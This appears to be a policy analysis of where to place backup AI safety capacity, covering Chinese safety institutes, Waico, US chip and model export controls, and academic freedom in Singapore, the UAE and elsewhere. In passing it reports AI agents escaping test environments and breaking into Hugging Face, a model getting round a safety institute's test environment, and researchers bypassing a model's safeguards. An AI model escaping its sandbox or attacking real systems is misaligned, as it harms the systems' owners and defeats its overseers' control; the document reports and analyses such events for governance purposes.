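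In Beijing, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, led by Xue Lan, works on international standards for evaluation. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is not a member of the association. The Beijing Institute's ForesightSafety Bench covers catastrophic risks and agents that act on their own. Other Chinese scientists wrote SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on topics including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

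These groups lack independence from the developers they might have to judge. Triolo points out that the Shanghai laboratory is a developer, a state-supported institute, a commercial operation and a possible examiner of its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The British institute has no such power either, but it does not sell models.

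Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, explains Chinese safety work to foreigners and foreign work to Chinese companies. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private conference in Berkeley, according to a Politico report relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the Americans mostly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

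Concordia's work is the part of China's safety capacity most exposed to a political shock in the West, because its value depends on people in both countries being willing to receive the group's staff. A ban on such visits would barely affect the laboratory in Shanghai. Concordia's Singapore office is also the only part of this capacity that a Western funder could plausibly support directly, though foreign money might reduce Beijing's trust in the group.

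### Rules on agents that escape control

In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, sets out the policy's main demands. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and must guard against poisoned training data and tampered algorithms. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

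The policy doesn't specify how good a developer has to become at any of this. A mandatory national standard for agent safety, which officials had begun drafting by September, could do so. Companies must meet China's mandatory standards but may ignore its recommended ones. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, said the agent safety standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

The worry behind these rules predates the agents. A safety framework that the cyberspace regulator sponsored in September 2024 said one could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get out of their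 test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done that in July, when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

China's regulators can also delay the release of AI models without relying on companies' goodwill, which no Western safety institute can do. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, and released them after the rules took effect that August. So far, the government has used this power mainly to control what chatbots say. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that most new public models must register and pass a series of tests generally aimed at political and social dangers. Until officials publish the new standard, it is unknown whether it will test agents for loss of control as strictly as the existing rules test chatbots for forbidden opinions.

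### Waico

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or Waico, is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and hosts in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. More have joined since, and Chinese officials counted 38 founders by 12 August. No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed.

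Singapore has not signed either. Among the Gulf monarchies, Oman was one of the original 29, according to Ameerudheen's *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain are missing from the list of 37 members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). That list is one short of the official count, but the missing state is not Singapore, which was still considering an invitation in August, according to the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority").

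Singapore, the UAE and Qatar belong instead to Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on chip supply. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) quotes an Indonesian minister who sees no necessary conflict between the two groups. Washington may disagree, as Sytnik reports a draft American warning that states joining the Chinese body could lose their place in Pax Silica. So far the threat concerns Kazakhstan, which belongs to both.

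Waico offers very little safety capacity. Its stated aims include safe AI, but its first priority is to help developing countries train people and gain access to the technology, and its second is to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers. Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 training places over five years. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on how much of the budget one donor may provide, and that it creates no permanent scientific body, although Waico intends to help coordinate technical standards. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open whether members will shape those standards or simply adopt China's.

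Waico is still being set up. By 10 November China had become the first founder to formally approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). At the first summit, in Beijing that month, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Alvin Graylin, in the same collection as Triolo, argues that Western governments should take part as observers and help with evaluation standards. Waico could one day spread safety tests to countries that have none, but it does not yet have people who can test a frontier model.

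### Placing capacity and counting it

The earlier formula also applies to capacity that nobody in the West has funded. Suppose that China's own safety work has a 0.3 chance of being lost over ten years, independent of events in Washington (ρ = 0). It then survives in 70% of the cases where capacity at home is lost, compared with 40% for the closely tied democracy in the example. To be worth as much as that democratic backup, about 57% of the Chinese work would have to be usable by outsiders (0.40/0.70). If they can use a quarter of it, the score is about 0.18. Even that is generous, because the score is calculated as if the Chinese field were equal to what would have been lost.

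The figures are invented, but recent history supports a correlation near zero. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the head of the American safety institute resigned soon after. The Chinese association appeared in February. In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, and the official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The expanded safety framework followed in September, and the agent policy in May 2026. Chinese activity grew while the American institute shrank. Singer and colleagues even suggest that Washington's withdrawal could leave China room to lead.

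China's AI safety work is still tied to the West through ideas and chips. Chinese researchers had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, but the British and American AI safety institutes prompted them to seek one of their own, and they still borrow methods from abroad. If Western research stopped, they would have fewer new methods to borrow. Graylin heard in Shanghai that frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia-class hardware that Chinese companies use through partners abroad. Several people told him that American restrictions leave the companies with less computing power for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and a company short of chips also has fewer dangerous models to test.

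The larger danger to this capacity is domestic. China's leadership dropped zero-Covid within weeks, and it could lose interest in the risk of losing control of AI as quickly, or decide that the researchers who warn about it are a nuisance. Neither change would make China more likely to lose safety capacity at the same time as the West.

China's own work also affects which backup a hedger should fund elsewhere. A centre in Singapore that tested open-weight models would partly duplicate work Chinese researchers already do. But it would have no models of its own to protect, and it could publish results that embarrassed a Chinese developer. If the British institute could no longer test unreleased American models, Chinese laboratories could not take over that work, because they can examine GPT or Claude only after release and from the outside.

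### What leaves the country

Models are the easiest thing to get out of China, because foreign researchers can study the open-weight systems of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and others without asking anyone there. In August 2026, the British institute independently found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get round one of the institute's test environments. After the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful.

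Access to Chinese open models could narrow. Graylin cites July reports by Reuters and the *Financial Times* that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most capable models. Heads of the laboratories told him they felt no pressure to close their weights. Either they had not heard of the plan, officials disagreed about it, or it was more limited than it sounded. A hedger who expected to fall back on Chinese open models should recognise that their supply also depends on political decisions. If Beijing restricted new releases, weights already downloaded would soon be out of date.

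Chinese safety methods are also useful abroad. Anyone can use the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, its published test results and benchmarks such as SALAD-Bench, and Chinese scientists contributed to the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Concordia's newsletter, for example *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), summarises official speeches, company promises and technical papers in English. Without such summaries, much Chinese work would reach only those who read Chinese. Paying for more of this translation would be a cheap way to increase the share of Chinese work that outsiders can use, and it would not require an office in Beijing.

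Few findings about particular systems reach people outside China. The regulator announces which models have registered, but not how they performed in its tests. Singer and colleagues could not always tell what the member institutions had tested for, or how well. A serious accident might be the hardest thing to learn about. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the research firm Trivium, says in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that the government's handling of Covid-19 suggests it would close itself off after a major incident rather than share what had happened. The contrast with the United States is weaker now that the American centre keeps its test reports private, but the British institute still publishes.

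On this evidence, a reasonable guess is that a quarter of China's AI safety capacity is usable, mostly in the form of open models and methods. After a Western collapse, Chinese researchers would preserve some of the knowledge of how to test AI, but they would give the rest of the world little warning about a specific Chinese system.

### Optimists and sceptics

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) makes the optimists' case by collecting statements by Chinese officials and scientists. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to look for signs that China would agree. The memo quotes Xi's call at the Shanghai conference to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and a Chinese ambassador who told the UN Security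 Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to press the stop button. It also quotes warnings about extinction from Zeng Yi and from Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

The memo quotes selectively and leaves out statements that point the other way. Many of its official quotations come from speeches to foreign audiences, where officials risk little by talking about cooperation. It also dates the association's founding to June 2025, when Singer and colleagues published their paper about it, but the association was founded four months earlier. The scientists only advise the government, but their warnings are better evidence, since Yao has also said at a conference in Shanghai that humans will be eliminated "if we don't do anything".

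The sceptics look at what officials and companies do. Graylin's contacts told him that companies treat safety as regulatory compliance and that regulators mostly use the word to mean control of information. They also said that companies hardly prioritise the risk of losing control of AI, although some safety institutions have begun to attend to it. Chan sees only limited signs, mainly in cybersecurity, that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously. State media dismissed the American calls in September for a slowdown as self-serving.

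Triolo and Graylin attended the same conference and came away with different impressions, partly because they were looking at different people. Triolo writes mainly about the institutes, where he sees more expertise each year and thinks the argument over whether China needs dedicated safety bodies is largely settled. Graylin writes about the companies and their regulators. Triolo's account is more useful for counting the world's safety researchers, and Graylin's for judging how safe the next Chinese model will be. The agent standard, which companies will have to meet and foreigners will be able to read, may show whether the institutes' concerns have reached the regulators.

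## How far do Washington and Beijing reach into these places?

An American election does not change who governs Singapore, Abu Dhabi or Beijing, but the American government still decides which chips and models researchers there can use. The Chinese government claims authority over technology first developed in China, even after its owners move abroad. Backup safety capacity that needs either government's permission is less independent than the host state's politics suggest.

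### Chips

American export rules sort countries into groups, which help determine what a seller may ship without a licence. Until July 2026 the UAE was in two groups meant for states that might spread missile, chemical or biological technology. On 10 July the Commerce Department moved it from both to a group for favoured partners. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American firms such as Amazon and xAI would no longer need licences for AI chips in the UAE.

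Everyone else still needs a licence. According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, a lawyers' summary of the rule, the exemption covers only a list of approved buyers, made up of Emirati government agencies, two local companies and some American AI companies with their subsidiaries. The two local companies' exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless the department renews it. A new safety institute in Abu Dhabi would have to get onto the list, apply for a licence or rent chips from a company that has them. In each case, an American official or an American-approved company would make the final decision.

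The department's reasons were mostly political. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* cites the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its help in the war against Iran, and notes that American approvals depend on matching Emirati investment in American data centres. The department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about it.

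A different president might therefore withdraw the favour, but that could help the hedge. WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Washington had blocked large chip sales to the Gulf for fear that the chips would reach China. The Trump administration dropped that policy in the same year it remade the American safety centre. If a later administration rebuilt the centre and restricted chip sales again, the Gulf's chip supply and American safety capacity would suffer at different times, which is what a hedger wants. But the evidence for this pattern is one change of president.

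Qatar received approval for 300,000 chips on 23 November 2026. Up to 200,000 will go into data centres that American companies own in Qatar, so a Qatari research group using those chips would rent them from an American company. The rest will go to QAI, the state's own AI company.

In Singapore, American officials have worried more about resale to China than about local use. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with misleading suppliers about where servers would end up, and the home affairs minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Since 19 November 2026 data centres anywhere in the world have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power on American chips to companies based in China, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* on HeadTopics, a German news aggregator. That rule would probably not affect a small institute in Singapore, but it would affect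 Chinese companies that train models abroad.

HeadTopics also reports that by May 2026 Washington had approved selling China 879,868 older Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the number requested. Few had arrived by July, partly because Beijing had at first blocked the imports.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to approved partners for defensive cyber-security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic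 could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details that would help outsiders assess it. Law firms and white papers, including the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), have since called the order the first use of export controls on a live AI service.

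On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos, including for foreign partners. The commerce secretary's letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the licence requirement for any "deemed export", the American term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Because export controls cover such transfers, an order like this can stop foreign staff from working with a model in San Francisco as well as in Singapore.

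The formal restriction lasted 18 days. Anthropic attributes its end to a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. SC Media UK attributes it to a system for verifying users' nationality, which Anthropic's account does not mention. If Anthropic does have such a system, Washington could cut off foreign users next time without cutting off Americans, and would have one less reason to lift the restriction.

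Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exception for allied governments, so British testers would have lost access too. They were testing Mythos 5 in July, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later examined a security incident that happened during those tests. Private groups had less standing. Legion, a start-up that makes legal AI tools, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, SC Media UK reported. A safety organisation with a branch abroad would have been in much the same position.

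Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and harmful to global safety. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. In September, the British institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. It was the first major model to skip the institute's pre-release tests, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

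Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects this to continue. He thinks Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. TNW notes that Britain's institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, so the one withheld model might be an isolated decision. The White House's later request to withhold new models supports McBride's view, though the institute's evaluation of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October is evidence against it. His argument would apply more strongly to an institute in Abu Dhabi or Singapore, which has neither Britain's intelligence ties to Washington nor its record of finding dangers that American companies had missed.

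Washington can still restrict an American company's model when it runs on servers abroad. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said the company was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. Abu Dhabi's government will use OpenAI's models on computers inside the UAE, The National reported. Local hosting protects data and shortens delays, but the June order depended on who was using the model, and an American company would have to obey a similar order wherever its servers were.

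How much this weakens a hedge depends on the group's home country. In the earlier invented figures for Singapore, home and backup each have a 0.2 chance of loss over ten years, the correlation is 0.1, and the backup survives 72% of losses at home. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that Washington permanently bars foreigners from its newest models, and that the backup only tests those models. For an American group, the ban destroys only the backup, which then survives 0.72 × 0.9, or about 65%, of losses at home. For a British group that also depends on American models, the ban destroys both home and backup. The chance of losing both rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056, or about 0.150, and the chance of losing home rises to 0.28, so the backup survives only 46% of losses at home. Tokyo and Amsterdam would do no better, since the June order treated all foreigners alike.

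A British hedger therefore has more reason than an American one to fund work on open-weight models. But Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski note in their Surrey white paper that Washington has reportedly considered restricting American use of Chinese open models. If allies had to do the same, a country's main supply of models and its fallback would both depend on Washington.

### Shares in the laboratories

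The candidate states' own funds hold stakes in the companies that make these models. Singapore's GIC first invested in Anthropic in a $13 billion round in September 2025 and led a $30 billion round the following February, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also joined the September round. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI and is a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

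These stakes did not protect access in June. Singapore and Qatar both held shares in Anthropic through their funds when the company switched off its best models. The decision was up to the Commerce Department, and Anthropic's investors had no say in it.

The money may matter more for its effect on what a host government wants to hear. A state that owns billions of dollars of Anthropic shares loses money if a centre on its territory shows that Anthropic's newest model is dangerous. Ownership also exposes the host to the same losses as the field's donors. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, so a collapse in the value of AI companies could shrink grants from home just as it soured the host government on AI. Probably every Western democracy with a large pension fund has some of this exposure, but few have concentrated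 it so heavily in the state's hands.

### Bases and alliances

The Gulf states' security depends on the United States. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region, and Trump promised in October 2025 to treat an armed attack on the country as a threat to the United States. Washington has used this dependence to limit Chinese technology. To receive American chips, G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment and give up Chinese technology platforms, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). The article argues that choosing the American side put G42 on Iran's target list. An Emirati host's promises to Washington might also prevent a safety centre from running joint tests with a Chinese laboratory.

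Singapore has let American ships and aircraft use its bases since 1990, under an agreement that now runs until 2035, but it is not a US treaty ally. It also holds exercises with the Chinese armed forces. No American government has made it choose between the two countries, and its value as a meeting place for researchers would fall sharply if one did.

### Manus

The case of Manus, which makes an AI agent, shows Beijing's reach. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, partly to avoid Western regulators' suspicion and partly to raise money abroad. That December it sold itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing moved to block the sale and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, explains that being legally a Singapore company did not protect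 Manus, because its remaining presence in China gave Beijing grounds to claim jurisdiction. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer practising in China, said regulators had "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure" to the technology's origin.

Unlike Manus, a safety centre founded in Singapore by a British charity would have no Chinese origins, so Beijing would have less hold over it, and that hold would come through its staff. An executive who sells to AI companies told Ang that researchers at some Chinese customers cannot leave the country without informing the government. A centre that recruited senior staff from Chinese laboratories, or grew out of a Chinese organisation as Concordia's Singapore office did, would be closer to Manus's position.

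The Manus case is only partly comparable to a research group. Manus was a valuable company selling itself to a large American company, and Beijing wanted to keep its technology out of American hands. A research group that publishes its methods has little that Beijing would need to take back, though Beijing might still object to its findings if they concern Chinese models.

### Four signatures

The international statements these governments sign also help show whose side they take. Recent ones include the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, and the agreement founding China's cooperation body, Waico. About 60 governments and international bodies endorsed the Paris statement, which called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain refused, Britain because it found too little in the text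 on national security and global governance.

The newest is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026. It belongs to Pax Silica, whose founding declaration Singapore signed in December 2025. The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* reported that the founding declaration was non-binding. The San Francisco signatories promise to protect the sensitive technology and infrastructure behind AI from theft and illicit transfer, and "sensitive technology" includes knowledge as well as goods, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). They said much less about testing models or preventing accidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the signatories and paraphrases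 Beijing's objection to "closed, exclusive groupings".

| State | Paris statement, February 2025 | Waico agreement, 2026 | Call for control, September 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United States | No | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | No | No | Yes |

Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration and Saudi Arabia did not. Neither has joined Waico.

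Singapore and the UAE made identical choices, and both departed from Washington twice. Britain matched Washington on all four texts, although a democracy might be expected to be the more independent partner. But four texts are weak evidence. Two states that decided by coin toss would agree on all four one time in sixteen, and on exactly two of them three times in eight. Governments also had their own reasons for their choices. Britain stayed out of the September call, then signed a separate declaration on AI safety in Paris that November without the United States.

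Singapore and the UAE signed both an American security commitment and a call for stricter oversight, so a government can support both. The texts don't show what either government would do if Washington made it choose. European democracies may soon be in the same position. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week.

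The other evidence is just as thin. It consists of one export order against a released model and one forced reversal of a Singapore company's sale. These cases show that both governments are willing to act abroad without much warning, but they are too few to estimate a yearly rate.

### Each candidate's exposure

Singapore's exposure depends on what a hedger builds there. A repeat of June would slow its present institute but not stop it, while a unit that tested unreleased American models would be almost as exposed as Britain. Beijing could put pressure on staff with ties to China. The San Francisco Declaration's promise to protect "knowledge" could also eventually complicate the visits from Chinese researchers that make Singapore useful.

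The UAE is more exposed to Washington than its foreign policy or wealth suggests. It depends on American chips, models and air defences, and its access to the chips rests on a list with an expiry date. If the list lapses in April 2027, G42 could no longer buy chips without a licence, though the lapse would not disable those already installed. MBZUAI's own open models partly reduce the UAE's dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such efforts to Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built because it feared losing the American GPS signal.

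Qatar's approved chip supply is larger than the UAE's was a year earlier and mostly American-owned, so Qatar is at least as exposed. Saudi Arabia has accepted similar conditions on Chinese equipment. For both, the correlation with an American political shock is probably closer to the 0.3 used in the war example than to 0.1, unless chip policy moves in the opposite direction from safety policy.

China is the least exposed to Washington, because its safety researchers study Chinese models, which Washington cannot order withdrawn. But VOA reported that in November the two governments were negotiating over how to warn each other about safety problems and share testing methods. If they succeed, China's usefulness to outsiders will depend partly on its relations with Washington.

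## How free is research from state control there?

A centre that kept its chips and models through a dispute with Washington would still have to work with its host government, and safety research often produces findings that governments don't welcome. If testers in Abu Dhabi find that a model from G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, reveals patients' medical records, they need to be able to publish that. An employee who learns that a company hid a failed test needs to be able to report it without losing a job or a visa. The centre also has to be able to refuse if officials ask it to hold back a report until a sale has gone through, or to hand over its methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

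Singapore's government is probably the least tempted to interfere with research because it has no frontier developer to protect, although its sovereign wealth fund owns a large stake in Anthropic. The UAE and China have AI companies whose success their governments treat as a national goal.

### The Academic Freedom Index

The Academic Freedom Index (2026) is the best-known comparison of how freely universities work. Researchers at Friedrich-Alexander University in Germany produce it with V-Dem, a Swedish institute that also rates political systems. The index covers only universities, but these include two likely hosts for a safety centre, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi.

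Country experts, usually more than five for each country and year, rate five things:

- freedom to research and teach
- freedom to exchange and publish academic work
- the autonomy of universities from the state and other outsiders
- campus integrity, meaning the absence of surveillance and security raids
- freedom of academic and cultural expression

Each rating runs from 0 to 4. Some experts are stricter than others, so a statistical model estimates the true level of freedom together with each expert's rating habits. The Academic Freedom Index team also has experts rate common test cases, which makes their scales easier to compare. A second model combines the five ratings into a score from 0 to 1, with a range of uncertainty. The definition of academic freedom behind the score, which Our World in Data's *Academic freedom index* (2026) reproduces, includes the right of academics to criticise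 the institution or system they work in, a right that safety researchers depend on when they report wrongdoing.

The latest edition of the Academic Freedom Index covers 2025 and has a chart ranking 179 countries and territories. The table takes its rankings from that chart, and its scores are bounds inferred from the scores of countries ranked nearby. The Philippines, 14 places above Singapore, scored 0.589, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines’ Academic Freedom Index score drops to over 40-year low* (2026). Erasmus Magazine's *Academic Freedom Index* gives the United States 0.40. UOITC, an Iraqi university, reports 0.604 for Iraq, which is ten places below Britain, and a median of 0.240 for the Arab countries.

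| Country | Place among 179 | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 35 | above 0.60 |
| Japan | 62 | above 0.60 |
| Britain | 82 | above 0.60 |
| Singapore | 110 | between 0.40 and 0.59 |
| United States | 117 | about 0.40 |
| UAE | 149 | below 0.24 |
| Qatar | 162 | below 0.24 |
| China | 170 | below 0.24 |
| Saudi Arabia | 171 | below 0.24 |

The index comes with a warning that it can't show which of two countries is freer if their uncertainty ranges overlap. The ranges for Singapore and the United States probably overlap, so an American hedger should treat the two as equal. A British hedger would give up some freedom by moving work to Singapore, but none by moving it to Seoul or Tokyo.

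The American position is recent. The United States ranked 85th in the previous edition, according to Heterodox Academy's *The U.S. Ranks #85 on the 2025 Academic Freedom Index* (2025), although experts revise old ratings each year, so editions are not strictly comparable. American universities' autonomy fell from 3.3 out of 4 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025, faster than in Hungary, India or Turkey. Singapore has changed less, with a C in the 2020 edition and a present score that implies the same grade. Katrin Kinzelbach, who helps run the index, has described China as going "from bad to worse", according to The Youth Times' *Academic freedom declining globally, index finds*. Between 2015 and 2025 academic freedom fell significantly in 50 countries and rose in nine.

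Countries with more autonomous universities also tend to give individual researchers more freedom. The correlation between the two ratings is 0.91, but the same experts often supply both, and an expert who thinks badly of a government may rate the country low on both. The finding gives a hedger some reason to prefer a local body with its own board and funding to a government institute, which has no such autonomy.

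The index has two weaknesses as a guide to AI research. It mainly measures government interference, so Nigeria scores well above the Netherlands even though kidnappers have repeatedly abducted Nigerian students and staff. It also averages over all subjects, although a historian of the ruling party and a machine learning specialist at the same university may face very different levels of state control.

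### What happened to foreign campuses

Branch campuses are the closest precedent for a Western safety centre abroad. The host government issues the visas and often funds the campus, while the name and reputation belong to a university elsewhere.

In September 2019, two years before the National University of Singapore announced that Yale-NUS College would close, the college cancelled a short programme on dissent and resistance, an episode listed by AcademiaSG (2021), a group of Singaporean scholars. Managers said that the programme, designed by the playwright Alfian Sa'at, lacked academic rigour and might lead students to break the law. Yale asked Pericles Lewis, the college's first president, to investigate, and he found no government interference. The education minister, Ong Ye Kung, then told Parliament that academic freedom did not license political advocacy. If Lewis was right, the college's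 managers acted out of caution, without government interference, and a foreign partner can do little about that kind of caution. The government attributed the closure to cost, and the college had missed its fundraising target.

*Universities in Singapore*, by the Singaporean academics George, Chong and Ang (2022), argues that political leaders have made the country's universities less welcoming to research that challenges the status quo. Endangered Scholars Worldwide's *Singapore* adds that officials vet academic appointments through an opaque process. A safety centre at a Singaporean university might therefore be unable to hire a well-qualified critic and never learn why.

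The UAE's interference has been easier to see. New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi opened in 2010 with the emirate's money. In March 2015 an airline turned away Andrew Ross, an NYU professor who had studied the treatment of migrant workers, because the UAE had barred him. In 2017 the authorities refused security clearance to Mohamad Bazzi and Arang Keshavarzian, two NYU professors who were due to teach there. Bazzi attributed the refusals to their Shia backgrounds. NYU's journalism department in New York cut its ties with the campus, but the university stayed and said it could not control another country's immigration decisions. A safety organisation would be in the same position if the UAE refused a visa to its best biosecurity specialist.

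Matthew Hedges, a doctoral student at Durham University, went to the UAE to interview people about its security policy. He had no campus in the country to support him. Officers arrested him at Dubai airport in May 2018 and held him for more than six months, much of it in solitary confinement. In November a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for spying, which he and the British government denied, and the president pardoned him five days later. Nasser bin Ghaith, an Emirati economist who had taught at the Sorbonne's Abu Dhabi campus, received a ten-year prison sentence in 2017, largely for his social media posts. Neither man did technical work, but Hedges's subject was close to one that safety researchers would want to study, since the UAE's security services are likely users of advanced AI.

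Texas A&M's board voted in 2024 to leave Doha, though Qatar had done nothing to end the arrangement. Regional instability was one reason, but the board's chairman also said that the university's mission lay mainly in Texas and the United States. An American advocacy group had recently accused the campus of giving Qatar access to sensitive research, an accusation the university's president denied.

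The Cross-Border Education Research Team, an American academic group, keeps a list of branch campuses. By the early 2020s it had counted more than 300 in operation and several dozen that had closed. Campuses often close for financial reasons. The University of New South Wales shut its Singapore campus in 2007, within months of opening, because too few students enrolled. The counts suggest that most campuses survive, but they don't measure what happened to research at those that stayed open, so NYU Abu Dhabi counts as a success despite the visa refusals.

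### The laws that bind researchers

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister order a person or website to correct or take down a statement if the minister considers the statement false and the order to be in the public interest. The Act's definition of public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. The recipient can appeal to the High Court, but only after asking the minister to reconsider, and must comply in the meantime. More than a hundred academics objected to the bill, and the government replied that it covered false statements of fact, not research or opinion.

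Most of the orders have gone to politicians, activists and news sites, but at least one academic publication has received one. In September 2023 the government blocked East Asia Forum, a site edited at the Australian National University, saying that it had not posted a correction to an article about political scandals in Singapore as ordered. A finding about AI safety is usually a statement of fact that experts can reasonably dispute. If a centre reported that a ministry's chatbot leaked data and the ministry disagreed, the report could still be published, but the minister could attach a notice above it giving the official view. The office that administers these orders is part of IMDA, the agency that also set up Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

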